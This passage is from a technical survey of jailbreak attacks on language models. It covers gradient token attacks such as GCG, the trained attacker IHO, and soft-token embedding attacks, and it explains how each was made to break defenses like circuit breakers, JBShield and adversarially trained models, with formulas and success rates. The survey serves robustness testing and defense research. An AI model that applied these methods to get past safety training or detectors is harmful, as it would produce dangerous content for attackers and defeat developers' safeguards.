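The researchers ran GCG on only one of the twelve defenses, RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. They consider gradient-based attacks unreliable, but their experiments do not show that GCG would have failed on the other eleven.

Other results suggest that token attacks can work against two of the eleven. The methods in *Claudini* broke Meta-SecAlign-70B on most instructions, although the task was simpler. GCG with the REINFORCE objective had some success against circuit breakers.

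The group also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search attack both attempted 29 combinations of a task, a model and a defense. At least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries each. (The appendix lists a few success rates of 0.0% per submission, possibly because those figures count only attacks after which the system also completed the user's own task.)

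This comparison favors people, because hundreds of them could try each case while the search got a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two scored lower than the search. An automated attack can therefore match a skilled person and still miss many weaknesses. The search missed nine cases that someone in the crowd solved, so its failures should be interpreted as cautiously as GCG's.

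### IHO, a proposed standard attack

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* proposes Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) as a step toward an AutoAttack for language models. The paper sets out six requirements for such an attack:

- **Access:** it should need only the system's outputs.
- **Transfer:** what it learns should carry over to new requests and other models.
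- **Adapting:** it should adjust to each defense from the system's responses, without a person redesigning it.
- **Applicability:** it should take little manual work or engineering, and few queries to the system.
- **Efficiency:** the total compute should be low, including any training and judging.
- **Harmfulness:** it should produce seriously harmful answers, and do so more often when it gets more compute.

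IHO fixes its prompt length at 32 tokens, but the listed requirements do not specify which prompts a standard test should allow. They have no equivalent of ε, which limits how much an attack can change an image.

IHO trains a model to write attacks instead of searching for one prompt at a time. The attacker is a diffusion language model, which starts from blank positions and fills them in gradually, using the text on both sides. Training repeats four steps:

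1. The attacker writes many prompts for each request.
2. The target system answers them, and the StrongREJECT judge scores each answer.
3. For each request, the method pairs high-scoring prompts with low-scoring ones.
4. The attacker learns to write prompts like the better one in each pair.

For a better prompt p⁺ and a worse prompt p⁻, the last step minimizes

−log σ( β · [ log π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺) − log π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻) ] ).

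Here π is the probability the attacker assigns to a prompt, π₀ is that probability before training, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The loss falls as training raises the probability of p⁺ relative to p⁻. β controls how far the attacker can drift from its original behavior. No gradient passes through the target system, so it can include detectors or other parts that only return an answer.

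In the paper, each main attack has the same budget of 512 scored answers per request and succeeds if the judge rates at least one answer above 0.8. The table shows success rates in percent for GCG and IHO. IHO trained on 60 of the requests and used the other 40 only at test time, while GCG optimized its suffixes separately for every request. The last two rows add a detector that replaces harmful outputs with a refusal.

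| Target | GCG, 60 requests | IHO, 60 requests | GCG, 40 requests | IHO, 40 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 88 | 80 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85 | 87 | 82 | 97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53 | 73 | 60 | 80 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 62 | 0 | 72 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10 | 55 | 10 | 45 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2 | 57 | 0 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | – | 55 | – | 65 |
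| Circuit breakers with detector | – | 35 | – | 57 |

The budget of 512 answers does not include the optimization. IHO's six rounds of training used about 1,540 further answers per request. GCG ran for 500 steps. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one step takes as much compute as 92 answers, so 500 steps take as much as about 46,000. GCG therefore probably used more compute on the target, although IHO also had to train and run an attacker with 8 billion parameters and call the judge thousands of times. IHO's training covers many requests at once, so each additional request adds little compute.

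On Qwen2.5-7B, IHO broke 87% of the 60 training requests and GCG broke 85%, so GCG missed few of the known weaknesses. On the model with latent adversarial training, IHO broke 55% and GCG broke only 10%. GCG's chance of breaking a breakable request (its power) was therefore at most 18% on that model.

Suppose a tester thinks a request has a 50% chance of being breakable and applies the formula used earlier for image defenses. If GCG fails on Qwen2.5-7B, the chance could fall to about 2%. If it fails on the model with latent adversarial training, the chance is still at least 45%. If it fails on circuit breakers, the chance stays at 50%, because GCG found none of the weaknesses there. GCG is least informative on defended models, where developers most need a test.

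These figures probably exaggerate the gap somewhat, because IHO is trained with the same judge that scores its success. The paper repeats part of the comparison with HarmBench's judge, comparing IHO with Inpainting, the untrained attack it builds on. Against circuit breakers, training raised the success rate on new requests from 25% to 72% with StrongREJECT as the judge, but only from 50% to 60% with HarmBench's, so much of the first gain may be specific to StrongREJECT. On the two adversarially trained models, the gains were about as large with either judge.

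GCG also did worse than a much simpler attack on Llama-3-8B. Best-of-N, which only scrambles words and changes capitalization and characters at random, succeeded on 73% of the 60 requests, compared with 53% for GCG. Automatic judges have overrated Best-of-N before, and it never succeeded on either adversarially trained model. Even so, 20 points is a large gap, given that GCG can use the model's gradients.

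### Why a token attack fails

Weak search is only one possible reason that a token attack misses a weakness. The experiments with better starting points isolate this cause because they change only where the search begins. The other causes need different remedies, so running more steps after every failure may waste compute.

A token attack can miss a weakness because its loss leads the search in the wrong direction. JBShield is a defense that reads two signals from a model's internal activations, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its designers adapted GCG to the defense and reported a 0% success rate. Their version lowered the toxic signal and raised the jailbreak signal, although an attacker needs only one to be low.

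In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) kept GCG's method of choosing token swaps but replaced its loss. The new loss steers the model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal and penalizes the toxic signal, but leaves the jailbreak signal alone. Across five configurations of JBShield on Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best. Against the full defense, which also tries to make flagged prompts harmless, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. The original evaluation had also used an adaptive attack, but that attack's objective did not match how the defense makes decisions.

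A token attack sometimes misses a weakness because the set of prompts it can search is too small. R2D2 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained against GCG suffixes, and GCG succeeds on only 6% of requests to it. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 12% with their usual template, even with random search and a good starting point. When they replaced the template with a prompt containing an example of the behavior they wanted, they succeeded on 90% of requests without any search and on 100% with random search. The 6% figure is not directly comparable with theirs because it comes from another paper, which used different requests and a different judge.

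R2D2 had learned to refuse requests followed by a strange suffix, but it was mainly vulnerable to prompts in other formats. A tester could have run GCG for much longer without finding this weakness. The prompt that exposed it worked less well on Llama-2, so a standard test cannot simply use that prompt for every model.

A system can also have parts without usable gradients. If a detector is a neural network and the tester has its weights, the attack can add the detector's score to its loss. But GCG has no gradient to follow through Model Armor, a proprietary detector that Nasr and colleagues broke, or through MELON, which compares the actions that an AI agent takes in two separate runs. For this reason, *All you need to break LLMs* reports no GCG results for targets with a detector. A tester can still optimize suffixes on the model alone and send them to the full system, but the search then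 gets no information about what the detector blocks.

The causes often occur together. IHO differs from GCG in its search, its objective and the prompts it can write, so we can't tell which difference explains why it does better on circuit breakers. In the REINFORCE experiments, replacing the target-string loss with a judge's score raised GCG's success rate on circuit breakers from 2% to 23%, so the loss was part of the problem. Starting from the undefended model's harmful answers also helped, which suggests that the search was weak too.

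### Black-box default or tuned white-box attack

A black-box attack can test the complete system, including the parts without gradients, and IHO did so on eight targets without being adapted to each defense. Most research has also favored black-box attacks. Only six of the 34 jailbreak methods that Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) classify in *SoK* need white-box access. They attribute this preference largely to convenience, since black-box attacks work through a public interface and usually take less compute per attempt. But a developer testing its own model already has the weights, so convenience for outsiders is a poor reason not to use the weights in testing.

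The comparisons so far have also put white-box attacks at a disadvantage. In the IHO experiments, GCG minimized the usual target-string loss, while IHO optimized the score that decided success. GCG improved sharply whenever researchers fixed a specific fault by using a judge's score as the objective, a loss designed for the defense, or a better starting point. A fair comparison would combine and tune these improvements, and give both attacks the same judge, range of prompts and total compute. The white-box attack might well do better under those conditions. A tester with the weights can also combine the two approaches, for example by starting a gradient search from IHO's best prompts.

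This unused strength is a good reason to keep developing token attacks, but it does not make a failed run of ordinary GCG more informative. Most of the improvements depended on someone who understood the defense and redesigned the loss, or on materials from the defense's developer, such as checkpoints. A default attack has to work for testers who have neither. For now, this favors using a text-based black-box attack by default, then trying tuned white-box attacks on the requests where it fails.

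A new defense by Derya and Sunar measures refusal-related activations at several layers and token positions and flags prompts with unusual patterns. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times the usual compute. This is a better test than most because they gave the attacks full knowledge of the defense. But the attacks all kept GCG's search and suffix format, so the defense may still be vulnerable to other kinds of prompts, as R2D2 turned out to be after it had looked strong.

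## How embedding attacks work

In an embedding attack, the attacker feeds the model soft tokens, which are input vectors that need not match any token in the vocabulary. The attacker adjusts these vectors in small steps, as PGD does with pixels, which avoids GCG's large jumps between tokens. Continuous relaxations also search between tokens, but they must convert their result to real tokens at the end, and an embedding attack does not.

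### The attack step by step

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, proposed the attack as a threat to models whose weights are public. Their first version changed embeddings within the user's prompt. The version in *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) leaves the request alone and appends soft tokens to it:

1. Freeze the model's weights and look up the embeddings E(x) of the request x.
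2. Append k soft tokens, starting from the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks.
3. Add the target string, run the model forward and backward once, and compute the gradient of the target-string loss L with respect to every number in the soft tokens.
4. Move each of those numbers by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and every few rounds let the model write an answer.

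If s(t) stands for the soft tokens after t rounds, step 4 is

s(t+1) = s(t) − α · sign( ∇L(E(x), s(t)) ).

This is PGD without the projection Π. Like PGD, it uses the sign of the gradient and a fixed step size, and it changes every number at once. It subtracts the α term instead of adding it because this attack lowers its loss. Without Π, no ε limits how far a soft token can move, and nothing moves it back toward a real token.

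In the toy case from the description of GCG, the loss was (x − 2)² and the tokens were at 0, 1 and 5. An embedding attack that starts at 0 and moves in steps of 0.1 reaches 2 after 20 steps, where the loss is zero. Unlike a token attack, it can use this point even though no token is there.

Each step takes only one forward and one backward pass. An embedding in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so 20 soft tokens give the attacker 71,680 numbers to adjust at once. In the 2023 experiments, the attack made Llama-2-7B-Chat begin its answer with the target on every request, after 8.8 forward and backward passes on average. An attack counted as successful if the answer began with the target, and some of the answers then repeated one phrase over and over.

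Schwinn and colleagues tried five update rules and found signed steps the most stable. For harmful requests, they used 200 steps of size α = 0.001, so no coordinate of an embedding could move by more than 0.2. The step size and number of steps therefore limit how far an attack can move the embeddings, even when no formal limit is set.

### Versions and their allowed sets

Researchers use the name "embedding attack" for searches over quite different sets of inputs. In the table, V is the vocabulary, d is the length of an embedding, and h_l(x) is the model's internal state at layer l when it processes the request.

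| Version | Input or internal state | Allowed set |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, for comparison | E(x), then E(v1), …, E(vk) | every v_j is in V |
| Free soft tokens | E(x), then s | s is any point in ℝ^(k×d) |
| Soft tokens with capped norm | E(x), then s | ‖s_j‖₂ ≤ r for every soft token j |
| Perturbed request | E(x) + δ | ‖δ_i‖₂ ≤ ε for every request token i |
| Perturbed inner layers | h_l(x) + δ_l at chosen layers l | ‖δ_l‖₂ ≤ ε_l for every chosen layer |

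A sequence of k free soft tokens can represent any suffix of k real tokens, which matters for the argument that embedding attacks bound token attacks. If the soft tokens are capped, they may be unable to represent some of these suffixes.

An attacker can also optimize for one request or for many. With N requests, an individual attack may choose different soft tokens s1, …, sN, whereas a universal attack uses the same soft tokens for every request and minimizes the average loss. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used only universal attacks, to rule out answer forcing, in which the model emits a string that the attacker supplied through the optimization, whether or not the model's weights already encoded it. A single perturbation that works on many different questions can hardly contain all their answers. Their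 embedding attack perturbed an introductory line that all the test questions shared, with a cap on the perturbation's norm.

**Caps on soft tokens.** A cap can make the attack stronger in practice, even though it shrinks the allowed set. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) restores a projection by clipping each entry h of a soft token to the range

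v̄_h − a·σ_h to v̄_h + a·σ_h,

where v̄_h is the average of that entry over the vocabulary, σ_h is its standard deviation and a sets the width. The experiments used only optimized input and a target string, with no request at all. A success had to begin with the target, contain no refusal phrase and avoid heavy repetition. With 40 input vectors, half of them starting as real tokens, the success rate on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 83% after 100 steps to 62% after 1,000. With clipping at a = 5, it was 82% and 83%.

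According to the checks from image research, more steps should not hurt an attack. They hurt this one because it kept optimizing the opening while the text after it became incoherent. No single cap solves the problem. With only one input vector, the same cap of a = 5 gave a success rate of 8% after 1,000 steps, compared with 88% without clipping and 95% with a = 20.

Some embedding attacks make small changes to the embeddings of the tokens in a request. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) lets each token's embedding move a distance of at most ε. This restores the explicit limit used in projected gradient descent (PGD), and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes finding the perturbation with ordinary PGD. According to *MixAT* (2025), the resulting vectors generally don't match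 any token.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, replace the hard limit with a penalty on distance:

L + λ‖E − E(x)‖²,

where E is the altered version of the request's embeddings. When an attempt fails, the method starts again from the original request with a different target, up to four times in all. Schwinn and colleagues had avoided changing the request's embeddings in their 2024 attack because they feared that overfitting would spoil the text. Li and colleagues found that most answers stayed on topic. They also converted every altered vector to its nearest token and got back the original request, word for word, on all four models. The attack therefore has no textual form. Anyone who tried to turn it into text would end up sending the plain request.

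Such small changes may be enough because refusal is fragile near ordinary inputs. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) describes an attack that uses no gradients. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to the request's embeddings. GLM-4-9B refused the unaltered request, but with the noise, its outputs in different runs included an unsafe answer, an answer in another language and gibberish.

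Even an unrestricted attack may change the embeddings only slightly. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), successful attacks barely changed the length or direction of the vectors, so limiting the size of these changes offered little control over the attack's strength. Because unrestricted attacks "essentially always succeed" against every defense tested in the paper, the experiments limited which entries the attacker could change. In one setting for Gemma 2 9B, the attacker controlled the same 112 of the 3,584 entries in every embedding.

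**Inner layers.** An attacker can apply the same method deeper in the network, because the embeddings can count as the model's first internal state (*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, 2024). In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used PGD to perturb layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a separate cap for each layer. They changed only the positions of the prompt, not those of the answer. The attack may produce an internal state that no input could, not even a soft token.

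Sheshadri and colleagues used these attacks to train more robust models. Adding them and embedding attacks to refusal training took nine times as much compute as refusal training alone. R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes, took 6,558 times as much.

### Early results on aligned and unlearned models

In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues tested four open models from 2023, but only Llama-2-7B-Chat was a demanding test of refusal training. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model without refusal training, LlamaGuard is a classifier that flags unsafe text, and GCG had already broken Vicuna almost every time. The table gives success rates in percent on AdvBench requests to Llama-2. The researchers checked an answer after every tenth step and counted it as a success if it contained no refusal phrase.

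| Attack | Answer scored | 1 soft token | 5 soft tokens | 20 soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | first one to open with the target | 53.8 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| Individual | any | 89.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Universal, same requests | last | 79.4 | 88.5 | 95.6 |
| Universal, same requests | any | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| Universal, new requests | last | 89.7 | 89.0 | 66.9 |
| Universal, new requests | any | 98.5 | 100 | 99.0 |

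(For the last two rows, the attack was optimized on a quarter of the requests and tested on the rest.)

These rates depend heavily on counting an attack as successful if any of about 20 answers succeeds. The paper's appendix also describes giving the model the request, the soft tokens and the target, then generating 100 more tokens. If the researchers inserted the target themselves, this forced opening may account for part of the success.

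The table also shows that embedding attacks, like GCG on this model, can miss working solutions. With one soft token, the individual attacks failed on 10.6% of requests, while a universal soft token failed on only 0.4%, so the individual attacks missed a working solution for at least 10% of requests.

Fine-tuning is another way to remove refusals from a model whose weights are available. In one comparison, Llama-2 answered 88.8% of the test requests after 50 iterations of fine-tuning on 100 red-teaming conversations. A universal embedding attack optimized on 130 requests reached that rate after 30 iterations and 93.6% after 90, using about a quarter of the memory. The attack needed no examples of harmful answers beyond the target openings.

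Che and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they counted passes through the model. Fine-tuning took 1 to 16 forward passes and as many backward passes, while an embedding attack took 600 of each. GCG took at least 5,120 forward passes. The tasks and batch sizes differed, so neither comparison shows which method generally takes less compute.

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked models that had supposedly unlearned information, including a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. The attacks optimized for affirmative openings that did not reveal the answers. The best standard attack generated an answer at each of 100 steps and recovered correct answers to 25.5% of the questions. Also reading answers from the model's inner layers raised this to 30.9%.

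With no attack, drawing 100 ordinary samples from the unlearned model recovered 27.8%, so much of the apparent gain over a single answer came from having more tries. The attack did raise the share of correct answers, from 3.6% of ordinary samples to 9.7% of the answers that began with the target. Universal attacks and shorter ones worked better on this task, which suggested to the researchers that the others were overfitting the target.

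The attack raised a score measuring word overlap with the correct answers from below 0.3 to about 0.5 on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns invented facts and then unlearns them.

### The circuit-breaker case

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the circuit-breaker defense. It changes the internal states that lead to harmful answers, whereas most safety training teaches a model which answers to give. The defense should therefore work regardless of which prompt triggered those states.

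Training starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one trainable. Let r be the frozen copy's internal state on some text and r′ the trainable copy's. The method minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(r, r′)) on harmful texts

retain loss = ‖r − r′‖₂ on harmless texts and refusals

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The copies start out identical, so the cosine is 1. Training pushes it toward 0 at layers 10 and 20, which turns the harmful states in a direction useless for continuing the text. The retain loss keeps the model's other behavior intact. During training, the weight on rerouting falls by half, while the weight on retaining rises from zero to match it. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one GPU.

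The defense looked very strong. GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The group also ran an embedding attack with unconstrained soft tokens to approximate the worst case. That attack's success rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama-3 and from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral.

The group's own results give reason for caution about the embedding attack. On the defended Mistral, PAIR, a black-box attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 23.3% of the time. A white-box attack is usually expected to do better than a black-box one, but the embedding attack did not. On both undefended models, simply writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply also succeeded more often than the embedding attack.

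Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, were suspicious for a related reason. In other domains, continuous attacks without a limit reach 100%, although the two researchers conceded that this might not carry over to language models. They made three changes to the original attack:

- **Optimizer:** the original used plain gradient descent, whose results depended heavily on the step size. They switched to signed steps and kept the original learning rate.
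- **Starting point:** the original soft tokens began as a row of the letter x. After producing the target, the models often went on to write more x's. The new starting point was the embeddings of a few meaningful sentences, which they wrote once and never tuned.
- **Number of answers:** they generated an answer every five steps, 20 in total for each request, and counted the request as broken if any answer was harmful.

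| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 answers | 100 | 100 |

Schwinn and Geisler did not test the first two changes separately, so their individual effects are unknown. The third gives the attacker more tries, and the final 100% is not directly comparable with the original figures. The judge could also be a source of error, since models with circuit breakers often produce garbled text. The researchers read 20 answers the judge had marked harmful and found one mistake, on a request for which other answers were clearly harmful. Of 20 answers it had marked harmless, three were harmful. The new attack also reached 100% on Llama-2, Vicuna and Mistral-7B-v0.1, none of which had circuit breakers.

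An attack can be weak even when its search space is smooth. The first two changes raised the success rate on Llama-3 more than fivefold without extra computation. A tester who gets a low success rate from an unrestricted embedding attack should first suspect that the attack is weak, then vary the step size and starting point, check several answers, and compare the result with weaker attacks.

Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding attacks "unrealistically strong" for judging proprietary models and a relevant threat mainly to open ones. Zou and colleagues had used the same phrase about embedding attacks on language models in general. Schwinn and Geisler still recommend the attack as a sanity check and advise caution when reporting high robustness against unlimited continuous attacks. Derya and Sunar count the 100% result among those that set the standard for evaluating new defenses based on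 a model's internal states.

### Who can run an embedding attack

According to Li and colleagues, the attacker needs the tokenizer, the embedding layer, the ability to run the model, and gradients with respect to the input embeddings. The attacker must also be able to feed the finished vectors into the model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do all this, sometimes on consumer hardware. The model's developer can too, as can anyone who has stolen a copy of the weights.

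Users of an ordinary chat service or text interface can't run an embedding attack, because they can only send text, which the provider's software converts to embeddings. An attack optimized on an open model also can't be reused on a closed one, because each model has its own embedding space. A GCG suffix is text, so an attacker can at least try it on a closed model.

Interfaces that accept more than text restrict attackers less. An image, for example, is a nearly continuous input, although a gradient attack on it still requires the model's weights or a suitable substitute model. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which is another way to weaken its refusals without access to its input vectors.

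For these reasons, Beyer and colleagues call embedding attacks impractical for most real-world attackers. They are very fast, though, for a developer testing its own model. In the group's experiments, an embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request on one H100 GPU, while a set of six text-based attacks that included GCG took 1,731 seconds.

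## Whether embedding attacks bound what token attacks can do

A developer could skip the slow token attacks if a failed embedding attack guaranteed that they would fail too. One argument for such a guarantee is that tokens reach the model as vectors, and an embedding attack can use any vectors.

A proved bound is a success rate that no attack in a stated class can exceed. Two weaker relationships would also be useful, but they support weaker conclusions. An empirical over-estimate has been higher than the success rate of every attack tested so far, but the next attack may exceed it. A predictor only has to rise and fall with the success rate of token attacks, and it may be far below that rate on every model.

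### The inclusion argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Every suffix of n tokens is also a set of n vectors.
2. The lowest loss over all sets of n vectors is therefore at least as low as the lowest loss over all n-token suffixes.
3. So if even the best set of vectors fails, every n-token suffix fails.

To prove step 1, take any suffix v1, …, vn. The model looks up the embeddings E(v1), …, E(vn) and does all further computation on them. An attacker who sets the soft tokens to exactly these vectors gives the model the same input, so every probability the model computes is the same, and so is the loss. (This assumes that the model uses a token only through its input embedding. The step would fail for a model that looked up the token's identity again in a later layer.)

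Step 2 follows because adding options can't make the best option worse. With x for the request, d for the length of an embedding and V for the vocabulary,

inf L(E(x), s) over all s in ℝ^(n×d) ≤ min L(E(x), E(v1), …, E(vn)) over all v in V^n.

The left side is an infimum, the lowest value the loss can approach, because there may be no set of vectors that reaches it. Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on the size of their soft tokens, so the inequality applies to the attack they define.

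Step 3 is also sound, but it concerns the best vectors, and a tester only has the vectors that a search happened to find. A measured success rate is never higher than the best possible rate for its class. This gives two chains:

measured token rate ≤ best token rate ≤ best embedding rate

measured embedding rate ≤ best embedding rate

Neither chain implies that the measured embedding rate is an upper bound on the best token rate, or even on the measured one. Suppose that all 100 test requests have a working set of vectors, 60 of them have a working suffix of real tokens, and an embedding attack succeeds on 40. A good token attack could still reach 60%, which is higher than the embedding attack's 40%.

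The inequality also doesn't show that a token attack will succeed whenever an embedding attack does. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an attack that optimizes a single input vector against reasoning models. Replacing the vector with real tokens consistently destroyed the effect, because the tokens' embeddings were too far from the optimized vector for the attack to work.

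### What a local search can miss

Embedding attacks follow the gradient downhill from one starting point, and this can lead to the wrong place. Suppose again that an embedding is a single number x, and that the loss is the smaller of

(x + 1)² + 2 and (x − 4)².

This loss has a shallow valley with a minimum of 2 at x = −1 and a deep valley with a minimum of 0 at x = 4, separated by a ridge at x = 1.3. The vocabulary has two tokens, at 0 and 3. An embedding attack that starts at 0 moves left, because the loss falls in that direction, and after ten steps of 0.1 it reaches −1, where the loss is 2. A token attack that tries the other token gets a loss of 1. If the model complies whenever the loss is below 1.5, the embedding attack fails and the token attack succeeds. The best vector, at 4, still has a lower loss than either token, as the inclusion argument implies, but the embedding attack doesn't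 reach it from 0.

Real embedding attacks also miss solutions, as the first one on circuit breakers did. Schwinn and colleagues found that the success rate of their universal attack on Vicuna fell from 87.1% to 71.2% when they used more soft tokens. More soft tokens should give an attacker more options, so the decline suggests a problem with the search or with the target string it optimizes for.

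A tester can reduce the problem by starting the embedding search from several points, including the best suffix found by a token attack. If the search keeps its best result, its final loss can't be higher than that suffix's. But this only guarantees that the embedding attack does at least as well as the token attack already run, and a better token attack might still beat both. Proving a bound would require a guarantee about all possible vectors, which no exact solver can provide for a large language model.

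### Allowed sets that leave tokens out

Many embedding attacks also restrict the vectors, and then step 1 can fail. In the earlier toy example, the loss is (x − 2)² and the tokens are at 0, 1 and 5. If the attack starts at 0 and can move at most 0.5, the best vector it can reach is 0.5, where the loss is 2.25. Swapping to the token at 1 gives a loss of 1, which is lower than even a perfect search within that limit can reach.

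The balls used in practice are also small. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* sets the radius to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token embedding. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other would be 1.41 times that length apart, or 14 to 28 times the radius. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' altered vectors, which all converted back to the original request. The argument that embedding attacks bound token attacks holds under a cap on the radius only if the ball is wide enough to contain the embedding of every token.

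A universal embedding attack, which uses one vector for all requests, bounds only universal token attacks. Suppose the loss at embedding x is (x − 1)² for one request and (x − 5)² for another. The best shared embedding is 3, with a loss of 4 on each request. If there are tokens at 1 and 5, a token attack that treats the requests separately can use a different token for each and reach zero loss on both.

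Other token attacks lie outside the class for simpler reasons:

- **Length.** Twenty soft tokens can represent any suffix of exactly 20 tokens. They can't represent one of 40, and a tester who also wants to cover shorter suffixes has to run the attack at each length.
- **Position.** Soft tokens after the request leave the request itself unchanged, so they do not cover attacks that rephrase it, translate it or put it into a story.
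- **Several turns.** A conversation gives the attacker more text and lets them react to the model's replies. Enough soft tokens could represent the whole transcript, including the markers between turns, but that might take thousands of them.
- **Objective.** If no set of vectors makes the target string likely, then no suffix of the same length does either. A suffix could still produce a harmful answer that begins differently.

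If an attacker replaces every vector of the prompt, not just a suffix, the search covers all single-turn prompts of the same length, including rephrased ones. However, this makes the search larger, and the resulting prompt may no longer contain the request.

### Training against continuous perturbations

Developers have tested the link between vectors and tokens in another way, by training models to withstand small changes to their embeddings and then attacking them with text. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* introduced this method, called continuous adversarial training (CAT). For each harmful request x, it first takes ten gradient steps to find a perturbation δ of the embeddings, within the small ball, that makes a harmful answer likely. It then updates the weights to minimize

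−log p(refusal | E(x) + δ) + log p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ) − log p(normal answer | normal request).

The last term keeps the model useful. One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, which used batches four times as large.

The inclusion argument gives no reason to expect this training to stop GCG, because the ball around a request probably contains no other string of tokens, and a suffix adds positions that the training never perturbs. Experiments have nevertheless found some protection against suffixes. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* reports that CAT reduced GCG's success rate on all six models tested, for example from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna-7B and from 71.2% to 20.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. The perturbations seem to matter, because a version of the training without them did not make Gemma more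 robust.

But the protection was uneven. On Llama-2-7B, training cut GCG's success rate from 41.0% to 23.6%, but barely changed that of BEAST, which builds a suffix by beam search (18.2% to 17.2%). The success rate of GCQ, another suffix attack, rose from 5.6% to 8.0%. Some of the apparent robustness may also come from damage to the model. After training, Mistral-7B had one of the lowest GCG success rates, at 7.4%, but a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's on only 16% of ordinary instructions, down from 91%.

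The same paper proves a bound that links the two kinds of robustness in a much simpler setting. The model is a linear transformer, which has to infer a linear rule from N examples in its prompt, and the attacker may shift the last M examples by up to ρ. After training with perturbations of radius ε in the embedding space, the error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1),

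where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If the embedding matrix stays the same, a larger ε lowers the bound, which helps explain why training on vectors can protect against changes to the input. But the inputs in this setting are continuous numbers, the hidden constants could be large, and the last term does not shrink as ε grows. The result does not yield a success rate for token attacks on a real chat model.

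The gap is larger for attacks that rewrite the request. *MixAT* compares undefended models with models trained with CAT and with its own method, which paraphrases a request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. PAP paraphrases the request using persuasion strategies, while TAP revises it repeatedly, as PAIR does. The table gives success rates in percent on 40 requests, so each request counts for 2.5 points. The last column counts a request as broken if any of seven attacks worked, one of which is sending the request unchanged.

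| Model | Training | GCG | PAP | TAP | PAIR | Any of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | original | 47.5 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 |
| | CAT | 7.5 | 30.0 | 47.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |
| | MixAT | 22.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | original | 70.0 | 57.5 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 100.0 |
| | CAT | 5.0 | 30.0 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 92.5 |
| | MixAT | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | original | 70.0 | 60.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
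| | CAT | 12.5 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| | MixAT | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

On Llama-3-8B, CAT prevented most of GCG's successes but did nothing against TAP or PAIR. CAT's developers had noticed a related weakness when chatting with their models, which refused requests phrased as commands, like those in the training data, but accepted the same requests phrased politely. MixAT also protects the regions around paraphrases. It was trained on PAP's paraphrases, so PAP's zero success rates against it are unsurprising, but it was not trained on TAP or PAIR.

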